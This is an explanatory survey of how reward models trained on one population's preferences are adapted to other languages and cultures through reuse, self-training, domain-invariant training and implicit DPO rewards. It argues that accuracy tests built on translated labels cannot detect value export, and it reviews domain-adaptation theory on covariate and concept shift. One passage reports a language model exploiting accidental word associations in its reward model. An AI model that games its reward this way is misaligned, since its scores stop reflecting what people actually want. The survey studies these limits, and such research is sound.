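# Self-training reward models on new languages and cultures and the risk of exporting source-culture values

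## Reward models, unlabeled data and the question of whose values are learned

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a possible answer and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the answer. AI developers build reward models because nobody can write down in advance what makes a reply to an open question good, and they use the scores to train chatbots and other language models. The reward model learns from the choices of judges, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Most of the judges come from a few populations and often work in English, while people almost everywhere use the chatbots.

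Several research groups have tried to close this gap at low cost. They take a reward model trained on the choices of one group of judges, the source population, and adapt it to the language or culture of another, the target population. The adaptation uses only unlabeled text, meaning prompts and answers with no record of which answer anyone preferred. It often works by self-training, in which the model labels the new text and then trains on those labels. The adapted model may predict what the target population prefers, or it may apply the source population's preferences, with more confidence, to text that it used to handle badly.

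### How comparisons become a reward

The unit of training is the preference pair: one prompt with two answers, and a label that records which answer the judge preferred. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B to prompt *x* the scores *r(x, A)* and *r(x, B)*, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

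The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. To train the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model to minimize the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The chosen answer only has to be the better of the two, so it may still be incorrect.

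The formula also determines how disagreement among judges affects the scores. Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer A. The loss is then lowest when σ equals 0.7, which means A's score leads by about 0.85. The 30 dissenting votes only reduce that lead, and A still scores higher no matter who is asking. With a different hundred judges, the lead would change, and A could even score lower.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the scores to work. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this last step as

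$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is a copy from before this step, and the KL term measures how much their output distributions differ. The number β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

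RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a separate stage of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check advice about a family quarrel, so training for that kind of task relies on the judges' preferences.

### Direct preference optimization and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, a language model π* that reweights the reference model by the reward:

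$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities from two language models, and developers can use it to train directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

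DPO produces a reward model implicitly. For any answer, in any language the models can process, the implicit reward is β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the tuned model and π_ref is the model before tuning. It is positive for answers that tuning made more probable and negative for those it made less probable. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, computed this reward with a version of Llama 3 tuned with DPO on English data. They used it to pick the best and worst of ten sampled answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French, then trained on these pairs. The question of whose preferences are transferred therefore arises even when nobody has trained a separate reward model.

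### Why labels are scarce and text is not

Lambert writes that collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. As of 2026, he had found no open model whose developers had released all their preference data and the methods used to collect it. Yang and colleagues say good preference datasets are abundant in English but scarce in other languages, especially those with little digital text.

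*mR3* (2025) draws on a broader collection of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The votes cover 126 languages, but English makes up 52%, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%, and all the others together make up about a quarter. Another source, HelpSteer3, has about 40,000 human-labeled pairs in 13 languages. *CAPO* (2025) reports that several earlier projects built multilingual preference datasets but released none of them. It instead used machine translations that people had corrected, with the corrected version as the preferred answer. These corrections reflect real human judgments about correctness and fluency, but they would teach a model very little about what good advice is.

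The "source population" whose judgments a reward model learns can be an AI system standing in for people. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five widely used public datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels are based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders do not know how the newest commercial models balance human and AI judgments.

Unlabeled pairs, by contrast, take almost no effort to produce. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model can write as many different answers to a prompt as one likes. Yang and colleagues translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts with Google Translate and had the model write the answers. No Russian speaker wrote the prompts or answers in the Russian part of that data. Such text is in the target population's language but contains hardly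 anything else from them.

### Language, culture and judges

Work on transferring reward models often fails to distinguish three changes that can happen separately. A new language changes the words. A new culture changes the situations people write about and the norms that apply to them. A new population of judges changes whose choices the labels record.

Translating preference data changes its language but not the people or situations it came from. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) tests its adaptation method on questions and answers from three Reddit forums, including one for legal advice, machine-translated from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A model scores well on the Korean version if it picks the answers that the original data marked as preferred. This is a fair test of whether preferences are preserved in translation, but no Korean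 judges take part, and the situations are still those of Reddit's users.

Culture can also differ among people who share a language, such as English-speaking users in Nigeria and the United States. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate language from culture by giving three chatbots ten personal dilemmas, in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." When prompts in both languages stated the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more group-minded and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant shift. The effects are small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and AI judges scored the responses, so the directions may not be reliable. The results are still a reason not to use language as a proxy for culture.

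Preference labels also depend on who the judges are and what they are asked. *Whose Norms?* (2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and for each scenario asked separately about their personal choice and the social norm they perceived. A person can know a norm and dislike it, so the two questions may produce different labels from the same judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries to choose among AI answers that reflected different values, and preferences varied substantially within every country. A claim about "what Indians prefer" can therefore only describe what the majority of a particular sample preferred.

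### Contested pairs and value export

For example, an adult woman writes that her parents oppose the man she wants to marry, and asks what to do. Answer A says the decision is hers and suggests a kind way to tell her parents she is going ahead. Answer B advises her to wait, to ask a relative everyone trusts to mediate, and not to marry without her parents' blessing.

Populations are likely to disagree about how much say families should have in marriage. Pew Research Center's *Views on Gender Issues* reports a 2007 survey that asked people in 36 countries whether a woman should choose her own husband or her family should choose for her. In Brazil, 97% said the woman should choose. In Pakistan, 55% said her family should, and narrow majorities in Egypt and Bangladesh said both should have a say. *In-Law and Mate Preferences in Chinese Society* describes parents in collectivist cultures as often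 choosing their child's spouse or making the introductions.

If most source judges prefer A and most target judges prefer B, the pair is contested. If we replace A with a muddled answer that mistakes the parents in the prompt for the suitor's and ends with irrelevant advice about passports, majorities in both populations would presumably choose B, so the new pair is shared. Both pairs have the same prompt, so topic alone doesn't determine whether a pair is shared or contested.

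The Pew figures make a split likely but don't prove one. Respondents answered a question about principle almost twenty years ago, and someone who thinks families should choose may still find A the more helpful reply to this particular woman. It also matters which Pakistanis judge the replies. Among married women there, 59% favored the family's choice, while among women who had never married, 42% favored the family's choice and 42% a joint decision. Settling the matter requires native labels, which are judgements by members of the target population on material in their own language or setting.

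Value export happens when an adapted reward model follows the source population's preference on contested pairs. It has a simple measure. For a set *C* of contested pairs, let *y_S* be the answer that the source majority prefers and *y_T* the one that the target majority prefers. The export rate is the share of pairs on which the model scores *y_S* higher:

$$E = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,\,y_S,\,y_T)\in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y_S) > r(x,y_T)\,\big]$$

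Comparing *E* before and after adaptation shows which way training shifted the model. The change in the average margin, *r(x, y_S)* − *r(x, y_T)*, shows whether the model has also become more confident.

The export rate means little without a check of the model's competence on shared pairs, because a model that cannot understand Urdu will pick at random and match the source population's preferences half the time.

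| Accuracy on shared pairs | Export rate on contested pairs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The model cannot judge text in this language |
| High | Near 100% | Value export |
| High | Near 0% | The model tracks the target population |
| High | Near 50% | No consistent side; the topics need separate inspection |

Much of the known trouble outside English belongs in the first row. M-RewardBench, a standard test that *CroCo* (2026) uses and describes, contains prompts and answers translated into 23 languages, and a model passes an item by picking the better answer. The answer key is also taken from the original, so the same answer counts as better in every language, and a drop in score means a loss of skill. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites low consistency across languages for AI judges, with a kappa of about 0.3, where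 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Noise could easily explain this without any influence from foreign values.

Overall accuracy can rise while export gets worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs with native labels, 900 shared and 100 contested. Before adaptation, the model gets 60% of the shared pairs right and follows the source population on 55 of the contested ones, so it has 540 + 45 = 585 correct answers. Afterward, it gets 90% of the shared pairs right and follows the source on 85 of the contested ones, for 810 + 15 = 825. Accuracy rises from 58.5% to 82.5%, and the export rate rises from 55% to 85%. If the same pairs had source labels, those 85 contested answers would be scored as correct.

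### Two expectations

Some researchers expect preferences to transfer. Wu and Choudhury build their method on the idea that human preferences convey "domain-agnostic concepts" which a reward model can learn in one domain and apply in another. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) rests on a similar intuition, that the structure of evaluation is largely the same across languages. Its method breaks a judgement into qualities such as faithfulness, completeness and consistency, and learns, typically from English labels, how much each should count. The idea is plausible for those qualities, since a summary that leaves out the main event is bad in Thai too. It is less plausible for the marriage question, where judges everywhere may recognize both independence and respect for parents but disagree about how much each should count.

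The opposing view is that some preferences are local. *CRISP* (2026) points to growing evidence that reward models that perform well in general do not necessarily perform well on culturally dependent preferences. The survey on rubric-guided learning uses the example of Japanese and Korean honorifics, where what counts as respectful depends on who is speaking to whom. It proposes separating qualities that hold in any language, such as factual accuracy, from local ones, such as the right degree of formality. Both camps could accept that division and still disagree about how many preference pairs depend on local qualities.

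They also disagree about what unlabeled data can do, and the skeptics have a strong argument. Two target populations could produce exactly the same unlabeled text even though one prefers A in the marriage case and the other prefers B. An algorithm that sees only the source labels and this text gets the same input for both populations, so it must return the same reward model, which will be wrong for one of them. Learning theorists call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift and a change in the labeling rule concept shift. Unlabeled text shows only the inputs, so it cannot show whether the rule has changed.

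Populations that disagree about marriage probably write about it differently, and an Urdu advice column may well contain clues about which answer its readers would choose. But to use those clues, an algorithm has to assume some link between what people write and what they would like to be told, and labels from the source population cannot show whether that link holds in the target population.

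## Adaptation methods and the accuracy tests behind them

Every method that adapts a reward model without native labels relies on an assumed link of this kind, and researchers usually check the result with an accuracy test. Four prominent methods are using the source-language model unchanged, retraining it on its own confident labels, training it to represent two languages alike, and scoring foreign-language answers against an English instruction. All four raise accuracy. It is much harder to tell from these tests whether the methods also export source-culture values, because the answers counted as correct mostly came from the source population or an AI judge.

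### Reusing a reward model unchanged

The simplest method is to use a reward model in a new language without adapting it. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on ratings in one language and used them to improve language models that wrote in another. They expected this to work because a reward model starts out as a multilingual language model, which can already process both languages.

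For summarization they used Seahorse, a dataset of human-rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with roughly 8,000 to 14,000 training ratings per language. For dialogue they used OpenAssistant, a collection of human-ranked chat replies, in English, Spanish and Russian. They applied the scores through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. They then compared the new answers with those the same language model gave before either method was applied.

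GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-L judged most of the comparisons. Self-described native or advanced speakers of the target language also judged some, and they preferred the improved model in up to about 70% of them. Each language pair had only 250 human comparisons for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n, so the margins of error are about 6 and 10 points respectively. But the AI judges also preferred the improved model, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

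This is the best human evidence for any of the four methods, although an advanced speaker of Spanish may have learned it at school in another country. It is limited as evidence about value export because raters were told to judge summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and one of the two texts always came from the weaker model. In the example of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage, a rater in Lahore who would choose "wait for your parents' blessing" over "the decision is yours" may still choose "the decision is yours" over a confused reply, and her vote would count as a success for the transferred reward model.

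Wu and colleagues also tested the question more directly by measuring how often each reward model matched held-out ratings in the other languages. Most summarization models did better than always guessing the most common rating. The dialogue models usually beat 50%, but some did worse than a rule that looked only at the length of the reply. Human raters also disagree often. On Seahorse, two raters agree about 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish. Because the ratings are so noisy and the test doesn't separate shared pairs from contested ones, we can't tell from average accuracy whether the errors fall where the populations disagree.

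In one result that supports the optimists, both human and AI judges sometimes preferred answers obtained with a foreign reward model to those obtained with one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a same-language reward model picks up accidental associations with particular words, which the language model then exploits. If Spanish raters had wanted something very different from a summary than English raters did, the Spanish reward model should have had a clear advantage in Spanish. However, summaries of news and how-to articles leave little room for such differences. The researchers consider it a modest assumption that quality carries over between languages, but they expect less transfer on culture-specific tasks.

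### English data against translated data

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that reward models trained in English outperformed those trained in the target language, even when tested in that language. They machine-translated about 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, a standard English benchmark of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

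| Test language | Llama 3B, trained on translation | Llama 3B, trained on English | Qwen 7B, trained on translation | Qwen 7B, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

The Korean "target language reward model" learned from a machine translation of the English model's training text, with the same labels and no input from Korean judges. The experiment therefore compares original data with translated data. The original data works better for small models, but with the 7-billion-parameter model its lead shrinks to about a point, and in Spanish the translated data does better. These figures are averages, and the gap varies widely by category. On the Chinese test, the English-trained Llama model led by 27 points in Reasoning but trailed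 by 14 in Chat.

Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how training changes the underlying model. They compared the model's internal representations of the same passage in five languages and found that English training changed them least, while Korean training made them most similar across languages. This plausibly explains why skill carries over, but it doesn't address whose preferences the labels reflect. ArmoRM, another reward model, labeled more than half of the pairs in their pool.

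### What a translated answer key measures

The trouble with such a test can be written down exactly. Let *p* be the share of contested pairs in the test, *a* the model's accuracy on shared pairs and *E* its export rate on contested pairs. Suppose each label matches the majority of the population that supplied it. A translated test keeps the source labels, so the model's score is

$$A_{\text{translated}} = (1-p)\,a + p\,E$$

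If members of the target population labeled the same pairs again, the score would be

$$A_{\text{native}} = (1-p)\,a + p\,(1-E)$$

Exporting source-culture values raises a reward model's accuracy on translated labels and lowers it on native labels. Suppose the source and target populations disagree on 10% of the pairs in a test. Model A gets 95% of the agreed pairs right and follows the source population on 5% of the contested ones. Model B gets 92% of the agreed pairs right and follows the source population on 95% of the contested ones. Model B looks better with translated labels, scoring 92.3% to Model A's 86.0%, but with native labels it scores 83.3% to Model A's 95.0%.

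The translated score alone doesn't determine *E* either, because different combinations of *a*, *p* and *E* can give the same total. The score measures fidelity to the source population's choices. This hardly matters for a test of code or arithmetic, where *p* is close to zero. But if only 2% of a benchmark's pairs are contested, going from no export to complete export changes the total by only two points, so the benchmark may be a good test of skill but is almost useless for measuring export.

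Better translation doesn't solve this, because professional translators would make the Korean more natural but would not be asked which answer Koreans prefer. Accounts differ on how M-RewardBench, the 23-language version of RewardBench, was translated. *mR3* describes Google Translate output that people then filtered, while *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes professional human translation throughout. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) supplements M-RewardBench with a separate benchmark for culture.

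*mR3* also uses a different kind of test, IndoPref, which has 522 prompts curated in Indonesian, answers from five language models, and labels from human annotators. A reward model would lose points on such a test if it followed a foreign majority's preference where the local majority disagreed.

### Self-training on confident labels

Self-training takes a reward model further than direct reuse, because the model's own choices become training data. He and colleagues call their version semi-supervised reward modeling, or SSRM. They designed it to save on labeling and did not present or test it as a way to cross cultures. It works as follows:

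1. Train a language model on a small labeled set to read a prompt with two answers and output the letter of the better one. The probability of that letter serves as its confidence.
2. Use this model to label every unlabeled pair.
3. Keep the pairs on which its confidence is at least 0.8, and treat those pseudo-labels as certain.
4. Retrain on the original labels plus the kept pairs, then label everything again with the new model and repeat.

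In a Bradley-Terry model, a confidence of 0.8 would correspond to a score lead of about 1.39. The threshold is necessary because a model that trains on all of its own labels performs the same as it did at the start.

For the main experiment, He and colleagues pooled eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Llama-3-8B, with labels for a sixteenth of the data, scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised its score to 79.0, 82.8 and then 84.2, compared with 86.2 for a model trained on all the labels. The smaller Gemma-2B, with a quarter of the labels, rose from 52.4 to 62.5, compared with 65.8 with all of them. Self-training therefore closed most of the gap for both models. But the unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets as the labeled ones, so the experiment did not test whether the method would miss the preferences of a different population.

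The results for PairRM, a small existing reward model, were more mixed. Self-training on 990,000 unlabeled pairs, with no new labels, raised its average score from 58.0 to 70.1 but lowered its Chat Hard score from 53.3 to 43.0, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute a similar weakness in Gemma-2B to answer length, because the better answer tends to be longer in Chat and shorter in Chat Hard, and a small model struggles to learn both patterns. If that also explains PairRM's decline, self-training extended a preference for long answers to pairs where the shorter answer was better.

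PairRM's Safety score moved the other way, from 39.8 to 88.9. PairRM must have reversed its choice on about half of the safety pairs without seeing any labels for them, so self-training can do more than harden the choices a model already makes. In principle, it could reverse choices on contested pairs too. But every pseudo-label comes from the model's existing preferences, and nothing in the procedure would steer such a reversal toward the target population's view.

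He et al. address the worry that self-training merely makes the model more confident in its mistakes. After three rounds, Gemma-2B was more confident but also better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often it was right. This is good evidence within one population, but across two populations, which answer is right depends on whose judgments count. Suppose 90 of 100 source judges say the woman should decide about her marriage herself. A reward model that is perfectly calibrated to those judges gives that answer a probability of 0.9. The pair passes the threshold and enters the next round as a certain win, even if most target judges would choose the other answer. The new label also omits the ten dissenting judgments, which is one way pseudo-labeling can reduce diversity. The same filter would discard an Urdu question about irrigation that the model barely understands,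 even though nearly everyone would agree on the better answer.

Newer versions mostly refine how data is filtered or supplied. *GRAM* (2025) found that accuracy on RewardBench generally rose with more unlabeled data, and most of the gain came from the first 200,000 pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) pseudo-labels single answers as winning or losing instead of using unlabeled pairs. *GRAM-R²* (2025) also has the model write a rationale for each choice, then removes unreliable labels and weak rationales. *ConsistRM* (2026) creates pseudo-labels by combining the model's current predictions with the average of its labels from earlier rounds.

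This kind of consistency check should catch random errors because they vary from round to round, but a reward model that favors independence over parental approval in every round would still pass.

*PerSPL* (October 2026) instead handles disagreement by keeping a separate set of pseudo-labels for each user. It uses comparisons labeled by that user to estimate how reliable the reward model's scores are for them. With users from the target population, this could detect a mismatch that SSRM would miss, but it would require native labels, which the other methods are designed to avoid.

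### Domain-invariant training

Wu and Choudhury wrote their method, DIAL, for cases where the labeled and unlabeled data differ. It uses one language model with two small output layers. The reward head produces the usual score, and it trains only on labeled source pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The critic head produces another number, *d*(*x, y*), whose purpose is to tell source text from target text. Training first adjusts the critic to make the following difference as large as possible:

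$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\,[\,d(x,y)\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\,[\,d(x,y)\,]$$

A penalty keeps *d* from changing too steeply. Under that restriction, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. Training then freezes the critic and adjusts the language model to make the difference smaller. The two steps alternate until the internal representations of English and Korean text are hard to tell apart. The reward loss keeps good English answers away from bad ones, and the hope is that good Korean answers end up beside the good English ones.

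The cross-lingual experiment used Gemma-2B and the three Reddit forums, with 13,000 to 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs per forum. DIAL averaged 66.1% accuracy across the forums and the three target languages, compared with 62.1% for a model trained only on English. The largest gain was on legal advice in Korean, from 60% to 68%. On one forum in Chinese, DIAL did no better than the English-only model. Wu and Choudhury also trained an "oracle" with labels in the target language. It averaged 65.9%, so unlabeled text appears to have helped as much as labels.

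However, when DIAL matches the oracle, it is matching a model trained on Korean text labeled with English-speaking Reddit users' votes. The test's answer key consists of the same kind of votes.

Another of their experiments involves no second language but is more revealing. The source data were short fragments of student arguments, the target data were whole student essays, and people had scored each set separately. The model trained only on fragments reached a correlation of 0.52 with the human essay scores. DIAL raised it to 0.58, but the oracle reached 0.86. DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap here, compared with all of it in the translation experiment. Wu and Choudhury think the two tasks were too different to align well, and length alone might account for much of the difference. Even so, adaptation recovered least in the only DIAL experiment whose target labels came from fresh judgements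 of different material.

They also concede that DIAL can learn a shortcut. In a toy task of picking the odd one out of five foods, DIAL raised average accuracy on new food categories from 32% to 56%, where guessing would give 20%. But if every source list had four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list had four vegetables and a fruit, a model could align the representations of the two sets and still learn the rule "not the fruit," which gives the right answer for every source list and the wrong one for every target list.

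Something similar could happen with contested pairs even if the alignment went perfectly. Imagine that English and Urdu advice both contain answers that stress independence and answers that stress family approval. The easiest way to make the two languages look alike is to place the independence answers together and the approval answers together. The English labels then raise the score of the independence answers in both languages. The critic has no information about which Urdu answers readers prefer, so it can't object. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied target text as a remedy for shortcuts. That should help in the food task, where "odd one out" means the same thing in both sets, but not where the populations really do use different rules. (The theorem that accompanies DIAL assumes a single true reward function for both.)

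### Scoring answers against an English instruction

Yang and colleagues avoid aligning representations. They take the implicit reward of an English-tuned model and keep it as close as possible to the conditions in which it learned. To score the ten answers to a Russian prompt, the program replaces the prompt with its English original and puts a sentence in front that asks for an answer in Russian. With *G(x)* for this English instruction and |*y*| for the length of the answer, the score is

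$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid G(x))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid G(x))} - \alpha\,|y|$$

The last term penalizes long answers, which such models otherwise tend to overrate. The model trains on the pairs of best and worst answers, then repeats the cycle once.

Yang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language. In the four foreign languages, scores based on the English instruction agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 69% of the pairs, compared with 54% to 57% for scores based on the foreign-language prompt. When the model first translated the answers into English, agreement fell to 46% to 48%, about what chance would give.

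Yang and colleagues also tried a reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena, which agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 63% of the pairs. They conclude that their own method did better, but samples of 100 are too small for such differences to mean much. The comparison is also circular, because their starting model was trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels rest on GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4o then judged the results. A reward model trained on human votes could score lower simply because people's judgments differ from those of OpenAI's models.

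The main results depend on the same family of judges. On a multilingual set of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, or from 12.3% to 18.2% after correcting for length. In a separate run with less-resourced languages, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The model did get better at answering, and GPT-4 may well be a fair judge of whether a Bengali answer makes sense, but asking GPT-4 is a poor substitute for asking Bengali speakers what advice they want.

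Scoring against English could also remove information that a local judge would use, such as the honorifics in a Korean question. This experiment lost little of that information because its prompts were originally in English. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

### Successors in 2026

The 2024 studies used models that are small and weak by current standards, but their basic design is still in use. In *CroCo*, from May 2026, a reward model trained only on English preferences scores 64 answers to each prompt, and the prompts are machine-translated into six European languages. Training then pairs the best answer with one about two standard deviations below the average. AI models again served as judges, and they preferred both tuned models to the originals in nearly all comparisons. With the stronger judge, the 9-billion-parameter model won between 54% and 58% of the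 time across seven languages. The English-trained reward model also scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench, well above most of the results that Hong and colleagues reported on their translated tests in 2024.

*CroCo* also offers a reason to expect transfer. Preference training depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank against each other, so it does no harm if the reward model scores Danish answers uniformly lower. But this doesn't help with contested pairs, where populations rank the answers differently and a consistent English ranking would reliably be wrong for the target population.

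Translation has improved more than labeling has. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, but keeps the original choice of the better answer. Like the earlier datasets, this one doesn't include Swahili speakers' preferences.

Some researchers have begun to treat changing preferences as part of the problem. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) lists "implicit preference criteria" among the things that may differ between source and target. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains a strong reward model on a weaker one's preferences, then tests it on kinds of preference data it has not trained on, where gains from the original domain can fail to carry over. Its remedy keeps the model's representations close to those it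 had before training, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose its benchmarks partly to distinguish translated material from native speakers' data, which would at least reveal whether a judge did well only on translations.

### The case for transfer

Much of what these reward models learn is plain quality, such as whether the code runs, so these results don't show that the transferred preferences are mostly foreign values. Hong and colleagues saw some of their largest differences in Reasoning, where culture has little to do with the right answer. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, adding English labels improved the evaluator in English and in every target language, until the gains leveled off. One would expect this if most of the skill is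 common to all the languages.

For some purposes, a uniform standard is the goal. Few people would want a chatbot to answer a Swahili request for nerve agent instructions because it had learned to refuse only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews MPO, a method that works on the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers across languages and does not need preference pairs in each one. The paper reports that MPO does better on multilingual safety tests than ordinary RLHF or DPO. Someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe, and that will be harder to settle for questions about sex, religion or politics than for nerve agents.

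Proponents can also point out that the realistic alternative for a language with no preference data is often a model that answers badly. A Bengali speaker may reasonably prefer competent advice with a foreign slant to advice that makes no sense. The human raters in Wu and colleagues' study faced roughly this choice and usually favored the transferred model. To reveal value export, raters would have to choose between two equally competent answers that gave different advice, which they did not do in this study.

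## What domain-adaptation theory says about populations that disagree

Accuracy tests with source labels reveal little about contested pairs, but learning theorists have studied the more general problem of what any algorithm can learn about a target population from source labels and unlabeled target text. Their results are encouraging when both populations would label the text the same way, and otherwise show how much error an algorithm may be unable to avoid.

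### Covariate shift and concept shift

*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) defines the two kinds of shift in terms of an input *x*, here a prompt with two answers, and its label *y*. Covariate shift changes only the mix of inputs, *p(x)*, while concept shift changes the rule for labeling them, *p(y | x)*. There is covariate shift if an Urdu forum has many more questions about irrigation than an English one, but readers of both agree on which irrigation advice is good. There is also concept shift if the readers prefer different answers to the woman whose parents oppose her marriage.

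Unlabeled text can help a great deal with covariate shift. Suppose irrigation makes up 1% of the source pairs and 10% of the target pairs. Developers can give each irrigation pair ten times the weight in training, and in general a weight of

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

Calculating the weights doesn't require target labels. But the source data must contain some examples of everything in the target data, because a topic with no source examples would need an infinite weight. English preference data contains no Urdu, so reweighting alone can't adapt a model from one language to the other. DIAL tries to solve this by giving both languages similar internal representations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such representations as tools for problems where researchers assume the labeling function is fixed.

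Unlabeled data can even correct for one change in the labels, a shift in the proportions of the classes. Lemberger and Panico report an experiment in which a diabetes classifier was trained on equal numbers of two classes of patients, then applied to a population where the split was 20 to 80. An iterative method estimated the new proportions from unlabeled patients and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. It worked because patients within each class looked the same in both populations, so only the proportions had to be estimated. This method can't help with preference data, because developers usually shuffle the order of the two answers. The first answer therefore wins about half the time in every population, and the proportions contain no information about what people prefer.

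The field mostly sets concept shift aside. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines domain adaptation as the case where the inputs differ but the task is the same. By that definition, adapting a reward model to people with different preferences isn't quite domain adaptation, even when developers use its methods.

### The 2010 bound and its hidden term

The best-known guarantee in the field comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let *H* be the set of models that training could produce. Let ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) be the shares of source and target pairs on which model *h* picks the answer that the population's judges rejected. Apart from a term that shrinks as the unlabeled samples grow, every model in *H* satisfies

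$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) \;+\; \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The first term is the model's error on source data. The second, half the divergence, measures how much the source and target inputs differ. It is the largest gap, for any two models in *H*, between how often they pick different answers on source pairs and how often they do so on target pairs. It depends only on which answers the models pick, so unlabeled text is enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single model in *H* can reach on both populations.

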